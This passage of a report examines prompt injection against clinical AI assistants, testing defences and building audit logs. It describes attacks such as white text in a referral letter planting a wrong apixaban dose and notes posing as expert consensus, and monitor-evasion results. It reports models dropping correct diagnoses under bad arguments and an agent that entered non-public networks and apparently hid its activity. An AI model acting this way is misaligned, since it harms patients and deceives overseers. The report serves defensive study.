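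Lopez and colleagues also measured how much a doctor's suggestions can help the model. An expert list that included the right diagnosis raised the share of answers with that diagnosis by 20.4 points on average, a significant gain in all 21 settings. A list without it lowered the share by 5.4 points, so the suggestions improve the model's answers overall as long as the doctor has the right diagnosis more than about 21% of the time.

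That sum overstates the benefit of models using the expert list, because the list contained the answer. Some of the gain came from models copying it, and the researchers couldn't separate copying from better reasoning. A copied diagnosis doesn't help the patient, because the doctor had already thought of it. The loss occurs when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion is most valuable.

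In another experiment, the researchers had a doctor argue against the model's diagnosis. The table shows how often the model corrected a wrong diagnosis after a good argument, and how often it gave up a right diagnosis after a plausible but bad argument.

| Model | Corrected a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
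| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything, so the doctor could learn nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning was hard to mislead, but it also rejected the right diagnosis almost three times out of four. A hospital that tested only for resistance to bad arguments would choose it over GPT-5 without reasoning and miss how often it rejected correct diagnoses.

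The gap between the two columns is a better measure because it shows how well a model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. It is about 41 points for GPT-5 without reasoning and about 20 points with it. This comparison isn't quite fair to the reasoning versions, because their remaining mistakes may be on harder cases, where even a good argument is less convincing. Still, more reasoning seems to have made GPT-5 harder to persuade without making it better at judging arguments.

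Lopez and colleagues suggest that doctors using an easily swayed model should get its list before typing in their own. The doctors' list then can't influence the model's, and they can still correct the model afterwards.

They also tried adding a statement that the doctor wasn't confident in their reasoning, or telling the model that its user was inexperienced. In GPT-5 without reasoning, the misleading list had cut the share of answers with the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each addition closed that gap, and neither reduced the benefit of the expert list. The additions worked less well on the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without any addition, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one or both.

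## Which technical defences help, and how far?

Some defences change the model or what it reads so that it is less likely to follow planted text, but they don't rule out a bad answer. Others use ordinary software to restrict what the assistant can do when planted text does fool the model. These can block particular actions completely, but an assistant can still do a lot of harm without taking a blocked action.

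### Reminders in the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model to be careful. A team led by Mount Sinai tested such reminders on 20 open-weight models in a study published in Communications Medicine in September 2026. Each case gave the model an unsafe instruction and a choice between harmful and safe actions, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The reminders encouraged the model to verify any instruction that conflicted with safety, or pass the matter on. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

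The reminders therefore prevented about two in five harmful choices while adding only a few words to each request. Of the 601 cases, 501 were variants of 50 templates, which limited their variety. The researchers also compared groups of ten identical requests. In about a fifth of the groups, the answers fell into more than one category, and some groups contained both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tries its prompt once and gets a safe answer can't assume that the next answer will be safe.

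Reminders may do less against text that looks like part of the record. Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences with one of their own on the exam records they had attacked. These are the results for MDAgents, the system that sends harder cases to a team of models:

| Defence | Attacks that worked, Qwen | Attacks that worked, Llama | Accuracy without an attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
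| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Detector (PromptGuard 2) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| Detector (DataSentinel) | 18.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| Detector that removes text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Specially trained model (Meta-SecAlign) | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
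| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

The warning stopped almost a third of the successful attacks on Qwen and none on Llama. A warning is just more text in the same input, and the model can give a planted passage as much weight as the warning.

The results from MPIB, the medical benchmark, are just as uneven. Lee and colleagues tried a stricter system prompt that put the maker's instructions above anything in a retrieved document. The rate of severe harm from poisoned documents fell in 5 of the 13 models and rose in the other 8. For example, it fell from 26.6% to 10.9% for MedGemma-27B but rose from 64.1% to 71.9% for MMed-Llama-3-8B. With 64 such attacks per model, a change of a point or two is a single case, so some of this is noise. Still, a hospital can't assume a stricter prompt will help without testing it on its own model.

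### Filters and detectors

A filter reads the text before the main model does. It can block the request, cut out the suspicious part or only raise an alarm. One of the MPIB filters used a small language model to rewrite the user's message, keeping the clinical question and dropping any commands. It reduced severe harm from direct attacks in all 13 models, by between 3 and 18 percentage points. But no model's rate fell below 50.7% with any of the benchmark's defences. Lee and colleagues describe these filters as diagnostic tools and say they aren't fit for production.

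Filtering the retrieved documents reduced severe harm from poisoned documents in eight models, made no difference in three and increased it in two. Combining the two filters wasn't reliably better than using one, and it made some models refuse more harmless questions. Meditron-70B, a medical model, refused 16.0% of these without a defence and 33.6% with both filters, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed below 4%.

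The three detectors in the table did better, but PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel block the whole record when they detect an attack, so the doctor gets no answer. PromptArmor removes only the planted text. All three search mainly for instructions, but six of the eight attacks in that study tried to persuade the model without giving it instructions. A planted note claiming that a specialist team agreed on the wrong answer still worked in 31% of cases on Qwen and 44% on Llama, even with the best existing defence against it. When Sakib and colleagues ran PromptArmor on the planted texts from MPIB and another medical benchmark, it flagged none of them.

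Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, found the same weakness in a different kind of filter. The filter scored the text of each request by its similarity to 55 known injection phrases, its distance from normal examples and its use of suspicious keywords. It rejected 2 of the 20 attacks planted in chart fields, both stock commands, but missed lightly disguised commands and instructions written as physicians' notes. It did not block any legitimate requests.

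A longer list of phrases wouldn't solve this, because attackers can keep rewording their attacks. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

### Reading the model's internal state

A detector can also examine a language model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a second model to turn these numbers into short English descriptions, which they call the model's verbalised thoughts. The second model was trained alongside a third, which had to rebuild the numbers from the descriptions alone, so leaving out important information would have lowered the second model's score.

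A judge model then checked the descriptions and the answer separately for signs of manipulation. It never received the original input, so text planted there couldn't manipulate it directly.

The researchers used 50 real discharge letters and 19 medical images. One attack made the model leave out diagnoses and write a reassuring summary, and the other made it quietly favour a particular blood pressure drug. The planted text posed either as a hospital style guide or as a message from the system. For the letters, with Gemma-3-27B as the clinical model, the judge caught:

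| Attack | Posing as | From the thoughts | From the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Leave out diagnoses | System message | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Favour a drug | Style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Favour a drug | System message | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A fluent summary that omits the diagnoses looks normal to anyone who hasn't read the letter. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers under the same conditions as the judge also flagged almost none of the omissions.

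The attack in the last row is the most worrying because it got the drug into all 50 answers and the monitor missed 43 of them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor flagged 6 of 50 cases of this attack and 6 of 50 letters with no attack, so it detected this attack no better than chance. False alarms were rare on Gemma (at most 2 in 50 letters).

The judge's instructions also described the kinds of attack in the study, which probably made its task easier. Nobody has yet tested the method against an attacker who is trying to evade it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs two passes through the clinical model and a separate description for every token of the answer.

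### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train a model to prefer trusted instructions. Each training example combines a legitimate request with a document containing a planted instruction, and the model learns to answer the request and ignore the planted instruction. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained this way.

Training the model to ignore commands in documents hardly helped in the medical tests. Attacks on MDAgents worked 54.7% of the time with the trained model, compared with 60.9% with ordinary Llama, and accuracy on clean records fell by almost 20 points. The small gain makes sense, because this training doesn't teach a model to doubt a colleague's opinion. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. It was only about 7 points when the model worked alone, so the training may have made the agents discount useful messages from one another.

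Meta-SecAlign is only one model, and Sakib and colleagues tested no commercial ones. Kearns tested five small commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model followed some of the text he planted, by every route he tried.

### Checking opinions against the patient's findings

The defence in the last row of the first table came from Sakib and colleagues themselves. It doesn't look for attacks. Instead, it uses the observation that a model often rejects a planted opinion when asked to check it separately. After the system has given an answer, the defence works in four steps:

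1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgements support the system's answer. If none do, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The software deletes the judgements that the findings don't support, and the system answers again.

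In one record, a planted note citing expert consensus had changed the system's advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. The defence deleted the note because the findings didn't support it, but kept a genuine judgement that the baby was at high risk. The system then recommended the medication again.

Unless the findings are separated, the planted note can serve as evidence for itself. Without this separation, the expert-consensus attack worked in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% with the full defence.

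The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records, but it makes one model call per sentence, so a patient's full chart would cost more than an exam question. On clean records it changed only 0.2% of correct answers. It was less effective when an attacker kept rewriting the passage, and these attacks still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

The defence can also delete good advice. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen was right 37% of the time, and 83% when the record included a true note pointing to the answer. With the defence on, accuracy with the note fell to 52%. The checking model keeps only notes it can confirm, so it tends to discard a specialist's opinion on the questions where the model's own knowledge is weakest and the opinion would help most.

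The defence also treats the findings as correct, so if someone has changed the patient's weight or a laboratory value, it will check everything else against the false value.

### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

None of these defences reduces the success rate of attacks to zero, and security officials don't expect one to. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to treat prompt injection as a remaining risk and manage it. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he suggests, it may not be a good use for a language model. In interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC similarly told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, because attackers can bypass them, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

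Cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that every tool, outside data source and memory store gives attackers another way in. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports the guidance's most restrictive advice, that agents should ideally do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would exclude prescribing, which is sensitive and not low-risk.

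The leading laboratories don't promise a complete solution either. An issue brief from their joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes defending against prompt injection as ongoing work and points organisations that use agents towards controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as limiting an agent's access. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and SANS, a security training institute, call instructions in a prompt "suggestions" and say that the real control is to deny everything by default.

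### Planning before reading

One such control is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. David C points to two 2025 publications on this kind of design. One, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL. The other, partly by the same people, described design patterns for different kinds of agent. In one pattern, the model can only choose from a fixed menu of actions. In another, it writes a plan before it sees any outside text and can't change the plan afterwards.

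CaMeL combines a fixed plan with labels that show where each piece of data came from. Suppose that the doctor with the hidden text in her referral letter asks an assistant of this kind to draft the apixaban order. It could work like this:

1. A planning model receives the doctor's request and a list of tools. It never sees the letter.
2. It writes a short program: get the patient's age, weight and diagnosis from the letter, get her kidney function from the laboratory system, look up the dose in the hospital's table, and draft an order.
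3. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns only an age, a weight and a diagnosis.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the hospital's rules. A rule might say, for example, that patient data can't go to an address that came from a letter.
6. The doctor receives the draft.

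The hidden instruction to order 10 milligrams now does nothing, because no step in the program takes a dose from the letter. It can't add a step either, because the program is written before the reading model opens the letter. This defence works even if the reading model doesn't notice the attack.

The white text could instead give a false weight. The usual dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 milligrams twice a day. It drops to 2.5 if at least two of three things are true: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kilograms or less, or has poor kidney function on a blood test. This patient is 83 and weighs 52 kilograms. If the reading model returns 72 kilograms and her kidney function is normal, only her age counts, and the program follows its steps correctly but gives 5 milligrams, twice the right dose. The labels could help, since the hospital could require a weight from its own scales before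 any dose calculation.

Kearns reports that CaMeL solved most tasks in AgentDojo, a general test of AI agents, with provable security, but that it made the agents somewhat less useful. Some work is hard to plan in advance. For example, an assistant given the reasonable request "Arrange whatever tests this letter asks for" can't carry it out without letting the letter influence its actions. Researchers have also rarely tested these designs in clinical software.

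### Least privilege and fixed checks

A hospital can get part of the same protection more simply by giving the assistant less power. David C repeats a rule of thumb from social media that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outside clinic can suggest a drug but can't write orders in the hospital's system, so an assistant reading the clinic's letter shouldn't be able to write them either. This would prevent a lot of damage, but according to The Record, the person who proposed it admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

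The NCSC's interim advice is to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. Network connections should be off unless the task needs them, and staff should be able to halt the agent immediately. For an assistant that drafts visit notes, this could mean access to one patient's chart for the length of the visit, with no internet connection and no way to place orders.

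Fixed checks can limit how an assistant uses the powers it still has. Before an order goes through, ordinary software can compare the drug with an approved list and the dose with a limit. Doctronic says its Utah system does this, with a list of 190 drugs and doses that can't be changed. The software can also hold the order until a person approves it, though how well this works depends on how carefully that person checks.

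In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a checkpoint of this kind for AI agents in general. It runs on a separate computer that the agent has no credentials for, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules. Users sign their messages with a secret key. When the agent tries to use a tool, the checkpoint identifies the user who sent the latest signed message and checks whether that user may take this action with this file or recipient. Text in a document can't pass as a message from the boss because it lacks the boss's signature.

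Without the checkpoint, 15 models each refused between 38% and 100% of eight attacks based on real incidents, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the checkpoint, no attack succeeded on any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. In a separate banking test, the checkpoint blocked all seven payments or other actions the attacker wanted, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

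The zero is unsurprising, because the rules forbade these attacks and software that follows its rules will always block them. The guarantee fails if the agent can act without going through the checkpoint. In trials with two agent products whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the checkpoint. The checkpoint also won't block a planted instruction to do something the doctor is allowed to do.

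### Wrong but permitted

Kearns's experiment shows how much this last gap matters in healthcare. He compared two designs of a program that writes reports on hospital visits, including whether a patient has Covid-19. The original gave one agent every tool and built its prompts from data that a user could tamper with. The safer redesign split the work among several agents, each with a short list of permitted tools. It built the prompts on the server and included the filter that caught only stock commands.

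He ran 20 attacks through retrieved text and 20 through chart fields on each of five models. The redesign cut the success rate from 31% to 10% for retrieved text and from 42% to 25% for chart fields. It also removed a third route, tampering with the request on its way to the server, which had worked 59% of the time. Sorting the attacks by their aim is more informative:

| Aim of the attack | Original design | Redesign |
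|---|---|---|
| Make the agent use a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Reveal patient records or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved text | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis, through chart fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the attack still got the model to try to use the tool, but the software blocked it. The three remaining leaks exposed the program's instructions or settings, not patient records.

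Of the 35 attacks that still worked, the other 32 changed the diagnosis. They needed no extra tool or data, because stating a diagnosis is the report-writing agent's job. Two planted notes that read like a physician's instructions worked on every model in both designs.

For ordinary reports, the redesign added only 7 to 22 seconds and raised the cost by only 5% to 20%. The reports also became more accurate (86.5%, up from 72.5%), perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. These gains are relative to a design with a serious security flaw, so a hospital with better software should expect smaller ones. Kearns also scored the attacks himself, ran each one once per model, and sorted them by aim only after seeing the results. But the difference between 0 of 25 and 22 of 30 is too large for these problems to explain.

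A fixed check allows any action in a permitted set, and the set has to be wide enough for every patient. It includes apixaban doses of 2.5, 5 and 10 milligrams because each is right for someone. A general dose limit would have allowed the 10-milligram order in the referral case. A limit based on the diagnosis would have blocked that order, since nobody needs that much for atrial fibrillation, but it would have allowed 5 milligrams. To block 5 milligrams as well, the check would need the patient's correct age and weight.

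Each extra rule catches more errors, but someone has to write it, and it depends on more facts about the patient. Writing these rules is feasible for a drug with a published dosing table, but no such table exists for deciding whether a tired patient with mild chest pain can go home, which is the sort of question a doctor might want help with. The rules also can't catch omissions, because an assistant that leaves out a necessary test takes no action that the software could block.

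Kearns suggests keeping some facts away from the language model. His program used a separate image classifier to estimate the probability of Covid-19 from an X-ray, but the report-writing agent copied the estimate into the report, so planted text could change it. Instead, software could insert the estimate after the agent has finished, then compare the agent's text with it and send any disagreement to a person. He hasn't tested this, and it can only protect values that come from a trustworthy source other than the language model.

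## What must be recorded so that an AI-influenced decision can be reconstructed?

Some bad advice will get past every defence, so a hospital also needs to be able to find out afterwards what went wrong. In the referral case, the hospital can't tell from the signed order alone where the wrong dose came from, so it doesn't know whether to warn the clinic that sent the letter, change the model or talk to the doctor.

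The hospital also can't find any other affected patients. The same clinic may have sent 30 more letters with the same white text, and a search for 10-milligram orders would miss any patient for whom the text changed something else. If the woman has a serious bleed and her family complains, the hospital can show them the signed order but can't explain it.

### AI use outside the hospital's systems

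A hospital can log only the AI use that passes through its own systems. In 2026 Monument Health discovered that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions, and blocked the tool (ICT&health, *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns*, 2026). An EHR normally records which charts a physician opens, but it has no copy of what the physician typed into an outside website or what advice came back, so it can't show whether the advice affected anyone's treatment.

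Unapproved agents create a larger gap because they can act as well as advise. In the October 2026 report on such agents in hospitals, Bettelheim writes that those with broad access to records and billing systems could end up changing doctors' orders. If an agent does this through a doctor's account, the hospital's records may show that the doctor made the change.

Some health systems rely on telling staff what not to enter into AI tools. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* warns staff that the health system has no contract with the company covering patient data, and that the agreement OpenEvidence offers individual users is not a substitute. A doctor can follow this rule and still ask about "an 83-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation". That protects her privacy, but the hospital has no record of advice that may determine her treatment.

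Even if a hospital blocks a chatbot's website, doctors can still use it on their phones. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, acknowledge that a hospital's log would miss consumer chatbots on personal devices, so any count based on it may be too low.

Hospitals can instead integrate the tool into their EHR. The University of Texas Medical Branch has had OpenEvidence in its EHR since March, and clinicians sign in with their usual work accounts (UTMB, 2026). In December the company began offering hospitals this kind of integration for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A work account ties each session to a member of staff, but someone still has to store the questions and answers. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that is also integrating the tool, says OpenEvidence won't store patient information from the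 EHR. That is good for privacy, but a hospital with such an arrangement has to keep its own copy of the patient information the model received, because it can't get it from the company later.

### What an ordinary audit log contains

EHRs already have audit logs, mainly so that hospitals can see who has viewed or changed a patient's chart. The ASTM (2023) standard covers creating, viewing, changing and deleting records, along with the user's identity, location, date and time. US certification rules refer to an earlier version of this standard. According to *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2024), certified software must keep the log by default, use a synchronised clock and also record changes to users' privileges.

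For the referral, such a log might contain these entries:

- 11:38: the doctor opened the patient's chart.
- 11:42: the assistant opened the referral letter, the blood results and the guideline.
- 11:43: the doctor signed an order for apixaban, 10 milligrams twice a day.

All of this is accurate, but it doesn't explain the dose. The log shows that the letter was opened but doesn't include the text the software extracted from it, the system prompt or the model's draft. If the assistant uses the doctor's account, the log may even list the 11:42 entry under the doctor's name, although the doctor never opened the letter.

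### MedLog's nine fields

Noori and colleagues propose a separate log for AI, called MedLog. They took the idea from syslog, a protocol that computers and network devices use to send event messages to a central server. Each time any software calls an AI model, MedLog creates an event record with nine fields:

1. **Header:** the time, the server and a unique event number, with optional numbers that link the event to others in the same task.
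2. **Model:** the exact model and version, and any databases it searched.
3. **User:** the program that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it.
4. **Target:** the patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output.
5. **Inputs:** the prompts, instructions and data that the model received.
6. **Artifacts:** material from the steps in between, such as retrieved documents, messages among agents, confidence scores and written reasoning.
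7. **Outputs:** what the clinician or patient saw.
8. **Outcomes:** what happened next, such as whether the patient received the treatment and how they fared.
9. **Feedback:** ratings or comments from users.

The software sends the first five fields of the record when the model starts, then the others as they become available. A record therefore exists even if the model crashes, and staff can add an outcome weeks later. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* makes each of these messages write-once, so later messages add to the record without replacing anything.

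A hospital can start keeping these records without waiting for its suppliers. It can route requests through a gateway, a program between the assistant and the model that copies everything sent between them. The gateway copies the input after the assistant's software has assembled it, which is the version an investigator needs.

### What four deployments found

The version of the paper that Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) announced in June 2026 describes four deployments:

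| Place | The model's task | Patients | Event records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warn of worsening tetanus | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extract facts from charts for reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The most worrying finding, from Bern, was that the model gave much lower risk scores to patients who had not had a recent lactate test, a blood test for poor circulation. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 if the last test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, and the model had apparently learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk. A doctor could easily have mistaken a score that fell as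 the last test aged for an improvement in the patient.

An earlier evaluation on historical data had found only a minor effect because it left out the times when measurements were missing. The researchers could measure the real effect only because the log recorded each score with the age of the data used to calculate it.

The Bern records also confirmed a complaint from staff. The model sounded 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the unit stopped sending them those alarms. After an alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours, compared with 60% after randomly chosen times. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarm may not have caused the increase, since doctors might have noticed the same deterioration independently.

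In Ho Chi Minh City, alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, probably because the training data included few recovering patients. The software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so reviewers could use the records to find false alarms but not cases the model missed.

San Diego was the only site to log a language model, which answered each question seven times. On average, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time, but only 88.4% when the question was whether the patient had severe sepsis. High agreement doesn't prove that the answers were right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

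In New York, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%. Evening clinics made up only 0.07% of the records, so the problem might not have shown up in a smaller log. The model's predictions also got worse in severe weather.

All of these findings are patterns across many records. None of the four teams used the log to explain a single harmful decision or investigate an attack, and none of the models advised doctors in conversation. The deployments show that hospitals can keep such logs and learn from them, but no one has yet tested whether the logs would be good enough for a case like the referral.

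### Sampling, retention and delayed writing

Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital would produce gigabytes to terabytes of MedLog data a day. To reduce this, they suggest keeping a short record of every call and a detailed trace of only some. A hospital could trace calls at random or when a request looks risky, and it could trace every call during pilots and after major updates.

Sampling is good enough for finding patterns, but not for explaining individual decisions. Suppose a hospital keeps detailed traces of a random 5% of requests, and the same hidden text affects 40 patients. The hospital has an 87% chance of having a trace for at least one of them, so someone could discover the attack. But on average it will have traces for only two, and it can't check what happened to the other 38.

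Choosing requests by risk doesn't solve this, because a request has to look risky at the time to be chosen. An order for 10 milligrams of apixaban might not look risky, since doctors give that dose for another condition. Noori and colleagues also warn that this kind of sampling favours cases already recognised as unusual.

The choice of what to sample is especially important for retrieved documents, because MedLog lists them under artifacts, an optional field that a hospital may fill in only for its sample. A hospital could follow the protocol and still lose any hidden text they contained. It would be safer to keep the model's full input whenever the output leads to an order or a note in the chart. At 100 kilobytes of text each, 10,000 requests a day take up only one gigabyte. Scans are much larger, so MedLog stores a reference to the original file instead.

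A reference works only while it leads to the same file. If the clinic sends a corrected letter and the hospital overwrites the old one, the reference will lead to a harmless document. One remedy is to compute the reference from the file's contents, so a different file can't have the same reference.

MedLog also allows hospitals to keep summaries for longer than detailed traces. This saves space, but complaints can arrive years after treatment, when the detailed traces may have been deleted. ASTM's standard already requires hospitals to keep ordinary audit data for at least ten years.

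Delayed writing lets a clinic with an unreliable internet connection store records on a local device and send them when the connection returns. Even in a well-connected hospital, the software should write the log in the background so that a slow log server doesn't hold up an urgent alert. But a device may break or go missing before it sends its records, so the hospital needs a way to notice gaps, such as numbering events in order.

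### The event record for the referral letter

In the referral case, the assistant called the model four times. After each of the first three calls, the software fetched something the model had requested: the letter, the blood results and the guideline. The fourth call produced the draft. With MedLog's fields, the finished record of that call could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 4 of run 7731, following event 3. 6 October 2026, 11:42:07. |
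| Model | Supplier's name for the model, exact release and settings. Guideline library as of 1 October. |
| User | Referral assistant, version 3.2, acting for Dr A. |
| Target | Patient 20418. |
| Inputs | System prompt, version 14, in full. Dr A's request for a summary and a suggested prescription. From the chart: age 83, weight 52 kg. |
| Artifacts | Referral letter: the original PDF and all the text extracted from it, including a line calling for 10 mg that doesn't show on the page. Blood results of 5 October: normal kidney function. Anticoagulant guideline, version 7: 2.5 mg twice a day at this age and weight. |
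| Outputs | The draft as Dr A first saw it: a summary and an order for apixaban, 10 mg twice a day, with a justification. |
| Outcomes | 11:43:10: Dr A opened the draft. 11:43:48: corrected a misspelt name in the summary. 11:43:55: signed the order with the dose unchanged. 13 October: pharmacist queried the dose, and Dr A changed it to 2.5 mg. |
| Feedback | Dr A: none. Pharmacist: dose too high for age and weight. |

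An investigator can find the hidden line by comparing the extracted text with the visible page. The PDF alone might not be enough, because different programs can extract different text from the same file. The guideline was up to date and the blood results belonged to the right patient, so neither explains the dose.

The original draft and the edits show who chose the 10 milligrams. The signed order alone would look the same if the model had suggested 2.5 milligrams and the doctor had changed it to 10. AI-drafted police reports raise the same problem. MedLog has no separate field for a doctor's edits, so they go under outcomes here. The timestamps also show that the doctor had the draft open for 45 seconds.

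The model could have made the same dosing mistake without the hidden line. To test whether the line caused it, the hospital can run the same input several times with the line and several times without it. Repeated runs are necessary because a model may answer identical requests differently. If 18 of 20 runs with the line produce the 10-milligram order and none of 20 runs without it do, the line almost certainly caused the error.

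The record needs exact versions so that the hospital can run this test reliably. If the supplier updated the model on 9 October, the new version might ignore the line, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the letter was harmless. The hospital also needs the supplier to keep the old version available, and logging the version does not guarantee that.

The justification in the draft is much weaker evidence than these runs, because it may not mention what influenced the model. Most of the answers in the drug advert study did not mention it, and a model's written reasoning may also leave it out.

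Once the hospital knows the hidden line, it can search every stored input for it and contact affected patients. It can do the same for unintentional errors, such as an outdated guideline, by searching for every run that used that version of the guideline. Both searches need broad access to confidential records, so the hospital must protect the log as carefully as the charts and limit who can read it.

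The log stays in the hospital, but the woman's summary may go to a nursing home or another clinic, where a different assistant could read it. HL7 International's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide for the FHIR standard that health systems use to exchange records, would require a label on every item that AI has produced or changed. Details of the model, the prompts, the input data and any person who checked the result would be optional. The label alone doesn't show how much of the summary the AI wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it, so the nursing home might have to ask the hospital.

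### What an agent's record needs

An agent may take dozens of actions for one request, and each needs an entry with the tool call, the authority for it and the result. Suppose the hospital's assistant can also send orders to the pharmacy. Its record for the same visit could include:

| Step | Tool call | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the referral letter | Dr A's request; may read this patient's documents | Full text of the letter |
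| 2 | Fetch blood results | Same | Results of 5 October |
| 3 | Fetch the anticoagulant guideline | Same; may search the library | Version 7 |
| 4 | Save a draft order for 10 mg | May draft orders | Draft saved |
| 5 | Send the order to the pharmacy | None: Dr A hadn't signed | Software refused |
| 6 | Send the order to the pharmacy | Dr A's signature, 11:43:55 | Pharmacy confirmed receipt |

The refused call at step 5 is an early warning, because an agent that tries to skip the doctor's signature may be following planted text. The call did no harm, and a log of only completed actions would omit it. Kearns's redesign blocked several such tool calls, and a hospital that logs refusals could investigate after the first one.

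The authority column must identify both the agent and the person it is acting for, so the agent can't share the doctor's account. When one agent calls another, the record must include the whole chain of callers back to the original request. MedLog's user field can hold this chain, and its run and event numbers connect the steps. However, Noori and colleagues say future work should demonstrate the protocol on agents.

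The rules that authorized the agent can also change. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates patients' care, adds to the record the event that triggered each decision and the versions of the policy and care pathway in force at the time. If the hospital tightens its rules after the incident, an investigator can still check whether step 4 was allowed on 6 October.

The result has to include what the tool returned, since a bare "success" for step 1 would omit the text that misled the model. For actions, the best evidence comes from the receiving system, because an agent may report that it sent an order when the pharmacy never received one.

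The software that runs the tools should write these entries, because the agent's own account may be wrong or incomplete. Bettelheim describes a case from summer 2026 in which an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the agent appeared to try to hide its activity.

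## Can the record itself be relied on?

A hospital's log can mislead investigators even if it includes every field they might want. Someone may have changed an entry, an event may never have reached the log, or the hospital may have had to erase the patient data that would explain a decision. Even a complete, unaltered log can mislead a reader who assumes that the model's written reasoning caused its answer.

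### Changing an entry afterwards

Suppose that in the referral case an employee of the software company wants to protect the assistant's reputation. The log shows that the model drafted an order for 10 milligrams and that the doctor signed it unchanged. If the employee changes the draft in the log to 2.5 milligrams, the doctor will appear to have raised the dose.

Hospitals can detect such a change with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a 32-byte fingerprint whether the data is a single word or a whole library. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

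Logging software can chain its entries by computing each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the entry, `H` is the hash formula and `||` means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. This is how the employee's edit would affect three entries, with invented fingerprints of only four characters:

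| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model received the referral letter | 7c1e | 7c1e |
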